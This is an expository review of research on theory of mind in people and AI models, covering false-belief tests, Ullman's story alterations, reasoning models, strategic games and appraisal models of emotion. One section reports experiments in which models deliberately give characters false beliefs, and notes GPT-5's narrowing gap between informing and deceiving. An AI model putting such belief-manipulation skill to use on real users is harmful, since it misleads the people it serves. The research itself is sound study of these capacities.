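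Wang and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could get the information it would need to model what users think of it. For ten weeks, a question-answering program called Jill Watson replied to questions on the forum of an online class with 376 students. Every two weeks, the researchers asked students how human-like, intelligent and likeable they found it. Students who used a wider range of words in a post, or more complex language, tended to rate the program lower. A chatbot might therefore be able to estimate users' opinions of it from their text. But Jill Watson did not act on any such estimate, so the study cannot show that doing so improves conversation.

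### Do people do this themselves?

Some psychologists doubt that people mentalise in conversation as much as these arguments imply. In a 2003 experiment by Boaz Keysar and two colleagues, adults moved objects around a set of shelves as instructed by a "director" on the other side. Each participant had hidden a roll of tape in a bag and knew that the director was unaware of it. When the director asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette tape that both could see, most participants moved or tried to move the bag at least once. They could work out what the director knew but did not reliably take it into account. Davies (2006) reached a related conclusion from recorded dialogue, which gave more support to the idea that speakers save their own effort than to Clark's idea that they save effort jointly.

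If people begin from their own point of view and correct mistakes afterwards, a machine might do the same. It could answer the most obvious reading of a request and wait for the user to object.

This works only when someone notices the mistake. Keysar's director could see the wrong object move. The student would have no reason to object to a well-written email, because the chatbot would have understood her words perfectly. Her belief about the files is wrong, and she can't point that out. *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* (Brennan, 1998) argues that computers also tend to give users little evidence that something has gone wrong. In its example, a man tries to copy two files into a directory called "public", which he has forgotten to create. The computer copies the first to a file named "public", overwrites it with the second and displays only a prompt each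 time. Written conversation between people has a similar weakness. The subtitle of *Conversational repairs on Reddit* describes repairs there as "widely initiated but often uncompleted".

### Cheaper ways to read a mind

Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly accept that people keep track of other minds, but argue that much of this tracking can be simple. In their "minimal" theory of mind, an observer records which objects a person has encountered and where the person last encountered them. The observer can then predict that Sally will look for her marble in the basket, where she last encountered it, without having the concept of a belief.

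The record fails when it matters how a person thinks of an object. Suppose the student opens the storage website and sees her thesis folder, labelled with a string of digits. She has now encountered the folder in its new place, so the record predicts that she will go there for her thesis, but she won't because she doesn't recognise the folder as her thesis.

*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) gives examples of machines that manage without explicit mentalising. A program trained on records of people playing Coloured Trails, a negotiation game, did about as well as one that reasoned about the other player's thoughts. Maia, a chess program also trained on human games, correctly predicts a player's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options. People don't always mentalise either. If a colleague in a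 hot office asked them to open a window, most would do it without thinking, and would wonder about the colleague's reasons only if they noticed that the colleague was sitting closer to it.

Such shortcuts depend on familiar conditions. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe a cooperative counting task in which partners had to think about each other to find a strategy but could then stop, provided that neither the rules nor the partner changed. A chatbot talks to many people about almost anything, so it will often meet conditions that its shortcuts do not fit. However, its training data is broad, so fewer situations are new to it than to a game-playing program.

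### Tools that don't guess

Perhaps a computer should not behave like a conversational partner. The computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated this publicly in 1997. Maes defended software agents, programs that learn a user's habits and act for the user, for instance by sorting mail. She argued that people have to delegate because they face more information and more tasks than they can manage by hand. Shneiderman preferred direct manipulation, in which users act on objects they can see, as when they drag a file into a folder. He argued that this kind of interface is predictable and leaves users in control, whereas a program that guesses what they want will sometimes be wrong in ways they cannot foresee.

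Shneiderman had already written, in a passage Brennan quotes, that human conversation is "not necessarily an appropriate model" for operating computers. A screen can display choices far faster than a person can type commands, so he thought it better to show the choices and let the user pick. Maes answered that agents would complement direct manipulation and that users could decide how much to hand over to them. In a mail agent she had described earlier, the user set one confidence threshold for the program to make a suggestion and another for it to act.

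Brennan thinks that the contrast between tools and agents misses what matters. In her view, direct manipulation works well because it supports grounding. The objects stay visible, each action has an immediate effect, and the user can reverse it, which gives the user the kind of evidence that a good listener gives a speaker. She adds that a tool becomes more like an agent as soon as it does complicated processing that it can't display, as any chatbot does.

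A machine could also ask questions. A chatbot with a fixed rule to ask about backups whenever someone reports a lost file would save the student's thesis without modelling her mind. But the rule's author would have to foresee the mistake, and nobody can write a rule for every mistake users make. A chatbot that asked about everything would be tiresome, so choosing a useful question takes some idea of what this user may have got wrong. The machine could instead state its guess and let the user correct it. AI-ALOE's *ToMinHAI 2024*, a workshop report, mentions a simulated shopping assistant whose advice people accepted more readily when it told them its guess about which recipe they were making.

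*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI, What Are They Really Talking About?* (2025) objects to mutual theory of mind on different grounds. It argues that people and machines must adapt to each other to collaborate well, but that the machine doesn't need a theory of mind to do this, and that pretending it has one may do harm. The machine could adapt by using statistical predictions of what the user will do. The dispute is partly about words, since Wang and colleagues ask only for "an analog" of the human ability.

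### Misconceptions about building the ability

Developers who want the ability in their systems can still go about it badly. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe four misconceptions, which they say they have exaggerated for the sake of argument:

- *Humans have a module for theory of mind, so AI should have one too.* Robot designers often add a separate component for mental states. The human ability draws on many brain regions, and a care robot would need quite different skills to find out what a patient wants and to notice a lie. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggest letting the ability emerge from several social skills.
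- *Every social interaction requires advanced theory of mind.* They recommend that systems follow scripts by default and reason about the user's mind only when needed. In negotiation games the benefit falls off after three levels of nesting, and a machine that assumes deeper reasoning than people use will misread them.
- *All theory of mind is the same.* People find it easier to read those who resemble them, and autistic and non-autistic people may misread each other in both directions. A machine shares neither a body nor a life history with its users, so it should check its understanding more often than a person would.
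- *Current systems already have theory of mind.* Success on written tests may not carry over to live conversation, so they want researchers to test systems in real interactions.

Van der Meulen and colleagues' third point leads them to disagree with Cuzzolin and colleagues, who expect people to trust machines more once they realise that machines can reason as humans do. Van der Meulen and colleagues warn developers not to fake a resemblance to humans, because users who think a machine is like them will misjudge what it can do.

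### Necessary, helpful, or helpful for some tasks

The claim that machines "need" mentalising can mean three things, the first being that smooth interaction is impossible without it. This is false in general, because people easily use cash machines and file managers, which have no model of what their users think. It is more plausible for open-ended conversation, but even there the argument from prediction shows only that a system must anticipate people well, whether or not it does so by mentalising.

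A weaker claim is that mentalising makes machines better to deal with. Grice's and Clark's accounts give good reasons to expect this, but the benefit has to outweigh the drawbacks of wrong guesses and extra computation. Only experiments can show whether it does. Zhang, Wang and Zhang (2024) ran one with teams of people and AI agents.

The third claim, that mentalising helps with some tasks and not others, has the best support so far. Clark and Brennan's grounding criterion may explain why, since how much understanding is enough depends on what people are trying to do. A system can convert miles to kilometres without considering the user's state of mind, but it needs to consider the student's because she has asked for the wrong thing and will not learn this from a reply that simply provides it.

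## Tracking what another person knows and believes

A system that tracks beliefs starts from evidence about what happened and about what somebody saw, heard or said. In a test this evidence is usually a short story, and in a conversation it is whatever the user has written. The system then has to keep three things apart. For the student with the deleted thesis, they are:

- *The facts.* Her files are still on the storage service.
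- *The system's own information.* The chatbot knows that the service keeps deleted files for thirty days, but it can't check whether her latest draft had synced.
- *The other person's information.* She saw the folder disappear and doesn't know about the thirty days.

The narrator of a test story is always right, so the system's information matches the facts, but in a conversation the system may itself be wrong.

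A system's output can be a statement of what a person believes, a prediction of what they will do, or a reply that suits their belief. Researchers call success at the first two literal theory of mind and success at the third functional theory of mind. A system may wrongly assume that the person knows something only the system knows, or that the person is mistaken when they aren't. Many tests check only for the first error, so a system that always assumes people are mistaken will do well on them.

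### Working backwards from actions

People choose what to do by combining what they want with what they believe. Inverse planning runs this process backwards, from an action to the beliefs and desires that would best explain it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum described the idea in 2009 in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

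P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief, desire)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each combination of belief and desire before the person acted. The term before it is the chance that someone with that belief and desire would act as the person did. Multiplying the two gives each combination a weight, and dividing each weight by their total turns the weights into probabilities.

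Suppose a chatbot considers two beliefs that the student might hold about her files and two things she might want. It starts with even odds on the beliefs and an 80 per cent chance that she would rather hand in on Friday. She then asks for an email requesting an extension. With invented but plausible numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| She believes the files are | She wants | Prior | Chance of this request | Weight | New probability |
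|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | To hand in on Friday | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 60% |
| Gone | More time anyway | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 22.5% |
| Recoverable | To hand in on Friday | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Recoverable | More time anyway | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 12.5% |

The probability that she thinks the files are gone rises from 50 to 82.5 per cent. The probability that she wants more time anyway also rises, from 20 to 35 per cent, because the request is some evidence for that. The most likely explanation is still that she wants to hand in on Friday and thinks she can't, so the most useful reply is to tell her how to get the files back.

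The probabilities given for this request depend on an assumption about how sensibly people pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every observer needs an assumption of this kind, and inverse planning at least makes it explicit. The method's main drawback is that somebody has to list the possible beliefs and desires and supply the numbers. This is manageable for four combinations, but much harder for a chatbot, whose users might believe or want almost anything.

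Language models can help to fill this gap. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) recommends combining them with models of this kind. Two later systems move in that direction. AutoToM (cited in Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*) automates inverse planning for open-ended problems. Thought Tracing keeps several hypotheses about a character's mental state and weights them. Most researchers, however, study how well language models track beliefs on their own.

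### Kosinski's stories and Ullman's alterations

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that theory of mind may have emerged in language models as a by-product of their training. He had given them two kinds of false-belief story. One was the Sally-Anne story with new characters, in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. The other was a version of the unexpected contents task, in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside.

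Kosinski had the models complete sentences about each story and measured the probability they gave each possible next word. When the sentence described Sam opening the bag and looking in, GPT-3.5 gave "popcorn" a probability of 100 per cent. When it described what she believed before opening the bag, the model gave "chocolate" 99 per cent. The model seemed to distinguish the facts from Sam's belief. It also gave a 98 per cent probability that John would look for his cat in the basket. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that the model's overall accuracy in this early work was 93 per cent, about the level of a nine-year-old.

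Ullman made small changes to the same stories. Most of the changes gave the character a way to know the truth. The table shows how GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what the character believed.

| Change to the story | Right answer | Probability of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The popcorn bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read the label | Not chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
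| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | New place | 94% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, and John looks around | New place | 97% |
| Mark has phoned John to say he will move the cat | New place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | New place | 99% |

Even smaller changes to the text could alter the model's answers. An early version of Ullman's paper reported that GPT-3.5 also gave the wrong answer about what Sam, holding the transparent bag, was delighted to have found. Ullman later traced this error to an accidental double space in the text; with a single space, the model favoured popcorn, the correct answer.

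Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. A machine that answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 has probably memorised a table, and nobody should conclude that it is 99 per cent of the way to multiplying. By the same reasoning, GPT-3.5 had learned how stories of this type usually end.

This argument is strong, but some of the alterations test more than belief. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time and found that models often failed because they did not infer that somebody who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that spelling out such inferences corrected many of the errors. A model might therefore handle beliefs adequately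 but lack common-sense knowledge about transparent containers. This does not explain answers that imply Sam has forgotten what she put in the bag, or Mark has forgotten where he put the cat.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did poorly on them. People and models may both have followed the familiar script or overlooked the physical detail. Failing one of these items is therefore weaker evidence against a machine than Ullman supposed, at least where people fail in the same way.

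Kosinski's final paper, published in 2024, compared 11 models on 40 stories. A research assistant had written the stories without knowing the hypothesis, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about the level of a six-year-old. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the standard tests do not measure it.

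Ullman had already rejected this choice. He thought a test could be valid for children and not for machines, because children learn from far less text and there are independent reasons to think children and machines are built differently.

### Two conditions for a valid test

Quesque and Rossetti proposed two conditions for such tests in 2020, which de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, apply to language models:

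- The other person's mental state must differ from the respondent's own.
- No process simpler than mentalising can account for success.

The videotapes shown to Sarah the chimpanzee fail the first condition, because the man in the cage had no false beliefs. The Sally-Anne story meets it, but whether the story meets the second condition depends on who takes the test. A four-year-old has probably never heard the story, but a language model's training text may contain it many times, along with the answer.

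Ullman's changes address the second condition but no longer meet the first. Once the bag is transparent, Sam's belief is true, so a system could answer correctly by reporting the facts and ignoring what she believes. That system would fail the original story, while a system that had memorised the original would fail the altered one. A convincing test therefore needs both versions, and a model should get credit only if it passes both.

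Researchers have suggested ruling out several processes simpler than mentalising. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a reply to Kosinski, ask for tests of associative learning like those used in research on animals. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes a way to check people for a similar shortcut, by measuring how predictable each answer is from the wording alone and then testing whether the character's knowledge still affects people's answers. Models may also use a process that is simpler than mentalising but more general than memory. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found that one model solves false-belief stories partly with a general mechanism for detecting mismatches, which it also uses for outdated photographs.

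Ullman deliberately did not publish a systematic set of altered stories, because developers could train models on it. A model trained on every kind of exception would pass without anyone learning how.

### Strachan's battery of tests

Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025) reviewed 58 papers in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* and found that most work in the field had used false-belief tests. Strachan and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B five tests, on false belief, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories", whose characters do things like lie or bluff. Each model took each test in 15 separate chats, and 250 people took the same tests. The researchers wrote new items for every published test to check that the models were not repeating text they had seen.

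All three models and the people scored at or near the maximum on the false-belief test. The test also had a control in which the second character moves a different object, so the first character's belief stays true. GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, hints and strange stories. It scored lower than people only on faux pas, the one test on which LLaMA2, otherwise the weakest model, outscored people.

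In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The main question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the right answer is no. The GPT models answered correctly that Jill would be hurt, but when asked what Lisa knew, they usually replied that the story did not give enough information. Only two of 349 answers were that the speaker knew.

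The models might have failed to infer what Lisa knew, or they might have inferred it without committing to an answer. To test which was true, Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then got every item right. The earlier errors therefore came from caution about unstated facts, which the researchers suggest may result from training meant to stop models making things up.

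LLaMA2 succeeded on the original test because it favoured the answer "she didn't know", which is right for every item. Strachan and colleagues wrote three versions of each of six new stories. One version implied that the speaker did not know, one implied that the speaker did, and one left the matter open. GPT-4 shifted its answers in the right direction each time, as did a new group of 900 people. LLaMA2 answered no differently when the story implied knowledge than when it left the matter open. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those that had none.

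Without the extra experiments, the scores would have wrongly suggested that GPT-4 was bad at recognising faux pas and that LLaMA2 was better at it than people.

### What written reasoning adds

By January 2026, the older tests had become easy for reasoning models. In 2023, most language models had done worse than children aged seven to ten on some of these tests. De Haan and colleagues later gave the tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, which they could run with its written reasoning on or off. Grok made one mistake on the first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories, and the other models made none. Claude with reasoning also correctly answered every question about a set of longer stories with up to five nested mental states.

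De Haan and colleagues also rewrote Ullman's alterations, since newer models might have been trained on the originals. In one item, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it himself and then reads his label, "nike shoes". Almost every model failed two of the alterations. On the rest, Claude scored 100 per cent with reasoning and 70 per cent without it.

The two exceptions were the transparent containers and the object placed *on* something, and no model got full marks on either. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are trivial only to somebody who can picture the scene. The wording of the new versions may also be partly to blame. In Ullman's story with the cat on the box, John looks around the room before the question is asked, but in the new version Adu only enters it, so a model that predicts Adu will go to where he left his flower is not obviously wrong.

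One of Claude's errors suggests that reasoning helps it find answers it can already reach. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When asked why, it reversed itself and explained that Jake had put the toys in himself and knew the label was false. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models better at finding such answers, but does not give them a new kind of mentalising. They rely on a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that this type of training makes models more efficient at finding solutions, but only to problems the underlying model could already solve.

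This explanation is reasonable but unproven. Yue and colleagues did not study mentalising, and Claude with its reasoning switched off is not the model that existed before the training. A direct test would give that earlier model many attempts at each story and count the stories it got right at least once. De Haan and colleagues propose this experiment but did not run it.

Benchmark results that they reproduce from other researchers also make the evidence harder to interpret, though some support greater consistency. In FANToM, a test built on conversations that some participants partly miss, a model earns credit only by answering a whole set of questions correctly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did so 44 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for GPT-4o, which does not write out reasoning first.

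On ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories, o1-preview answered every false-belief question correctly but only 36 per cent of those in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, scoring 38.5 per cent on false beliefs and 80.5 per cent on true ones. When the smaller o3-mini reasoned for longer, its false-belief score rose from 62.5 to 99.5 per cent but its true-belief score fell from 65.5 to 28.5 per cent, leaving its average unchanged. Longer reasoning apparently made it more likely to attribute a false belief to the character, whether or not the character had one. The effect is not general, since the full-sized o1 did not get worse at true beliefs when it reasoned for longer. A chatbot with o3-mini's tendency would irritate competent users by treating them as mistaken.

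### From seeing to knowing

Before a system can track a belief, it has to work out what the person could see or hear. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on this step. The benchmark tests 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, adapted from 46 kinds of task, mostly from psychology. The best models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80 per cent overall. On the types of task that earlier benchmarks used, scores on most questions were close to the maximum. Models still scored about 15 points lower on average on second-order false beliefs than on first-order ones.

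The models did worst on questions about perception, such as what a scene looks like from another person's position. Their median score was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The human annotators agreed with each other on all of these questions.

GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on stories about hidden emotions but only 62 per cent on the See-Know task, which tests whether a person who has or hasn't seen something knows about it. Children learn to pass the See-Know task before they understand hidden emotions. The result fits Pi and colleagues' finding about the transparent bag. Keller and Eisenmann think the reason is that language models learn about the world from text rather than by looking at things such as transparent bags.

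Tong and colleagues told every model to reply with only the letter of its answer, which puts models trained to reason first at a disadvantage. GPT-5.1 also drafted most of the questions, although people checked them. OpenAI has since superseded GPT-5.1, so the scores describe the models of late 2025 and probably understate what current ones can do. The unevenness of the scores is more informative than the totals, because it shows that a model can average well on belief questions and still have trouble with a step on which beliefs depend.

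### Playing against an opponent

In all these tests, the model comments on a story it takes no part in. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instead had models play games where success depends on anticipating an opponent. They compared 2,099 model agents, each a separate run of one of four language models, with 251 people. The opponent was always a computer program, though the people thought they were playing another person.

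In the inspection game, the participant is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does best by predicting the employer. A player can approach this at different depths:

- *No mentalising:* repeat whatever has paid off.
- *First order:* track how often the employer inspects, and respond to that.
- *Second order:* also consider how one's own choices change what the employer expects.

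The program playing the employer used second-order reasoning. Some agents received an ordinary prompt, while others had to predict the employer's choice in each round before making their own.

| Player | Average earnings, ordinary prompt | Average earnings, predicting first | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No better than chance |
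| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Not tested | – |
| People | About 27 | Not tested | – |

The instruction to predict first raised earnings for all three models that received it, and GPT-4.1 then matched people's earnings. GPT-5, which already reasons before answering, matched them without the instruction. Sohail and colleagues attribute the gains to better reasoning about the opponent.

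That is doubtful for two of the models, which earned more even though they predicted badly, as the last column shows. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek worked in only 1.4 per cent of rounds and almost never changed its choice, which made it easy for an adaptive employer to exploit. When it had to predict first, it worked in about 40 per cent of rounds and switched often. Across the groups, those who switched more also tended to earn more. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from being harder to predict rather than from predicting the employer better.

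Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of each depth of reasoning to the players' choices. The second-order model best fitted the choices of people and GPT-5. It also best fitted those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini when they predicted first, while DeepSeek moved up only to first order. A good fit shows that the choices follow the pattern such reasoning would produce, but not that the system reasoned that way. The result for Gemini is a good reason to interpret these fits cautiously, because its predictions were worse than chance.

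The other game was rock-paper-scissors, played for 40 rounds against each of three programs that reasoned at different depths. The best strategy is to think exactly one step further than the opponent, since a player who thinks too far ahead prepares for moves a simple opponent never makes. For the models, the researchers replaced the move names with the letters J, Q and Z, because models tend to favour certain words.

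GPT-5 outscored people against all three programs and, unlike people, did better as the programs became more sophisticated. Its choices suggest that it adjusted its depth of reasoning to think one step further than each program. People did this clearly only against the simplest one. DeepSeek fell further behind as the programs became more sophisticated, and predicting first slowed this decline but didn't raise its overall score.

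The models had some advantages over people. In each round they received a record of the last ten rounds, which people had to remember, and they had no time limit, while people had three seconds to choose. Players who more often matched the opponent's depth also did not score reliably higher, which is odd if matching was the reason for GPT-5's success. The study provides good evidence that GPT-5 adapts to an opponent, but weaker evidence that it does so better than people.

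### Creating a belief

If a system understands how people come to hold beliefs, it should be able to bring one about. Moore and colleagues tested this through persuasion, with models presenting facts in a chat. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, took conversation away. Their models had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. In one practice task, Olivia must end up in the conference room believing that a laptop is in the desk drawer when it is really in the filing cabinet. A solution is to:

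1. Put the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches.
2. Send her to the conference room.
3. Move the laptop to the filing cabinet.

This is the Sally-Anne story with the model in Anne's place. Harder tasks combined up to three such goals or involved beliefs about beliefs. The researchers made 600 tasks from 120 sets of goals in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception. For each task, they also wrote a story in which the goals had already been achieved and asked the models questions about it. The table gives results for the 440 tasks that included a false belief.

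| | Answered every question about the story | Brought about the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | Not tested | 55% |

The four models performed similarly when they answered questions but very differently when they had to act. Acting is usually harder because a model must meet all the goals at once, whereas it can answer questions one at a time. GPT-5 is the exception. In 74 tasks it brought about the right beliefs but got at least one question about the matching story wrong. Slater and colleagues can't explain this, though they suggest that training models as agents may make them better suited to tasks that require acting. Question-and-answer tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a model will manage in practice.

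Both the models and the people found true beliefs easier to create than false ones. To create a false belief, a player has to control what the character doesn't see as well as what she does. Slater and colleagues find this mildly reassuring because it means models are better at informing than deceiving, but the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for most of the other models.

The human score is a modest standard. It comes from 40 online participants who made one attempt at each task after passing two practice tasks. They could drag people and objects around on a screen, because participants in a pilot had done unexpectedly badly with text alone. However, people's overall success rate varied less across the five settings, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, compared with nearly five for GPT-5. Changing the setting from a hospital to a hotel does not affect who saw the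 laptop move, so GPT-5's variation suggests that its success depends partly on the wording.

The tasks also make belief simpler than it is. The characters go where the player sends them, and they believe exactly what they have observed. A player could solve many of the tasks by keeping a record of who last encountered which object and where, as Butterfill and Apperly describe. Real users also draw conclusions from what they observe. The student saw a folder vanish and wrongly inferred that her thesis was gone, and a record of what she had seen would not include that inference.

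## Working out what someone feels from their situation

To predict what someone will feel about an event, an observer has to consider that person's beliefs and goals as well as the event itself. The fear of the student with the deleted thesis depends on her mistaken belief about her files, but also on what she wants. If she had secretly been hoping for an excuse to give up the degree, she might be relieved to lose the files.

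### From event to emotion

Appraisal theories describe how these things combine. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of an event, for example as good or bad for their goals, and the emotion arises from this evaluation. For the student, the chain runs as follows:

1. *Event.* Her thesis folder disappears.
2. *Belief and goal.* She thinks she has lost her only copy, and she wants to hand in on Friday.
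3. *Appraisal.* She judges that the loss wrecks her plans, that she can't undo it and that she caused it.
4. *Emotion.* She feels fear and shame.

Theorists differ over which questions make up an appraisal. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) uses five: how much the event matters to the person, whether it helps or hinders their goals, how certain things are, how much control they have, and who is responsible. A different answer to one question can change the emotion. If the student's flatmate had deleted the folder, the student would probably be angry rather than ashamed.

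People's appraisals of an event carry a good deal of information about the emotion they report. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which a simple classifier received people's ratings of 25 appraisals for 6,000 real events. It picked the reported emotion from 14 options 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing.

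An observer can ask the same questions on someone else's behalf. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, call this third-person appraisal and identify two ways it can go wrong. Suppose Bob hears that Sally received a glowing performance review. If he wrongly assumes that she knew it was coming, he won't predict her surprise. If he judges the review by what would matter to him, or to people in his own culture, he may miss what matters to her.

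### The gap between outcome and expectation

Spilling coffee, missing a bus and falling off a bicycle have little in common except that each is an unexpected loss, and that is enough to predict a bad mood. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, tried to find out which features of a situation observers rely on. They showed 100 people a game in which a character spins a wheel with three possible prizes. Each participant watched ten spins and rated how strongly the character felt each of eight emotions, from 1 to 9. The researchers tested seven features of the spins as predictors of these ratings and kept three:

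- *The amount won.*
- *The prediction error*, which is the amount won minus the average amount the character could expect from that wheel.
- *The size of the prediction error*, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. Including it allows a shortfall to have a stronger effect than a windfall.

For disappointment, the fitted formula was:

disappointment = 4.724 − 0.0292 × amount won − 0.0441 × prediction error + 0.0219 × size of prediction error

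Suppose Tom and Ben each win $60. Their wheels offer the same three prizes, but with different chances.

| | Tom | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of $20, $60 and $100 | 10%, 20%, 70% | 70%, 20%, 10% |
| Expected winnings | $84 | $36 |
| Amount won | $60 | $60 |
| Prediction error | −$24 | +$24 |
| Predicted disappointment | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Predicted happiness | 5.6 | 7.2 |

Tom would probably have won $100 and Ben $20, so $60 disappoints Tom but is good news for Ben. The formula also gives shortfalls more weight than windfalls, because each dollar below expectation adds 0.066 points of disappointment, while each dollar above it removes only 0.022.

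Participants did not rate relief, but the same numbers show why Ben would feel it. Relief depends on how much worse things could have turned out and how likely that was. Ben had a 70 per cent chance of winning $40 less, so on average he escaped a loss of $28, compared with $4 for Tom. Tom missed an average gain of $28, compared with $4 for Ben. Subtracting the missed gain from the escaped loss gives each man's prediction error, so Ben's +$24 comes almost entirely from the worse result he avoided.

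People can also use this knowledge in reverse. In a second experiment, 122 participants saw how a character felt but not where the wheel had stopped, and judged how likely each prize was. Their answers closely matched what Bayes' rule predicts from the formulas. Ong and colleagues extended the rule to cases in which an observer can see both the event and the person's face:

P(emotion | event, face) ∝ P(emotion | event) × P(emotion | face) ÷ P(emotion)

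An observer sees an athlete cry after winning a gold medal. The observer considers only joy and sadness, and thinks them equally likely beforehand. If the medal alone suggests a 10 per cent chance of sadness and the tears alone suggest 80 per cent, the combined chance of sadness is 31 per cent. Joy remains more likely because the medal is stronger evidence of joy than the tears are of sadness. This calculation matched people's judgements better than relying on only the situation or only the face.

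### Emotions that involve other people

The wheel game can't account for guilt, envy or gratitude, because nobody in it makes a decision or deals with anyone else. Houlihan and colleagues modelled a British game show that can account for these emotions. Two players each secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

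The model uses inverse planning to infer from a player's choice what he values and what he expected the other player to do. Besides money, he may care about not taking more than his share, not ending up with less than the other player, and how his choice makes him look. The model then compares the outcome of the game with these values and expectations in four ways.

| Calculation | What it measures | Examples of emotions |
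|---|---|---|
| Achieved utility | How much the player got of what he values | Joy |
| Prediction error | How far this differs from what he expected | Surprise, fury |
| Counterfactual for the other player | How he would have fared if the other player had chosen differently | Disappointment, relief |
| Counterfactual for himself | How he would have fared if he had chosen differently | Regret, guilt |

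The model weights each counterfactual by how likely the alternative was, much as in the calculation of Ben's relief. Finally, it converts the results into 20 emotions, using weights that the researchers fitted to the predictions of 554 observers.

Houlihan and colleagues compared the model's predictions with those of another 1,512 people, and agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.66 when they removed every value except money from the model. Money alone can't explain, for instance, why observers expect more envy from a player who split and got nothing, but more regret from one who stole and got nothing. The model could also adjust to individuals. From a photograph and a short description, observers assumed that a software engineer would mind being taken advantage of more than a city councilman would. Both the observers and the model predicted that the engineer would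 feel more envy when the other player stole.

Neither the wheel study nor the game-show study checked its predictions against what people actually felt. The models describe what observers *think* people feel. Houlihan and colleagues note that observers make systematic errors in some situations, so a machine that reproduced such a model perfectly would make the same errors.

Developers do not give language models these formulas, but the models' answers show some of the same structure. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) used stories based on a game much like split or steal and found that the models' judgements broadly followed appraisal theory. When the models predicted anger, unfairness seemed to matter more than whether the character had got what they wanted.

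### Emotional intelligence tests

Psychologists often test people's knowledge of emotions with short written situations and fixed answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original validation studies. The lowest-scoring model, Gemini, averaged 76 per cent.

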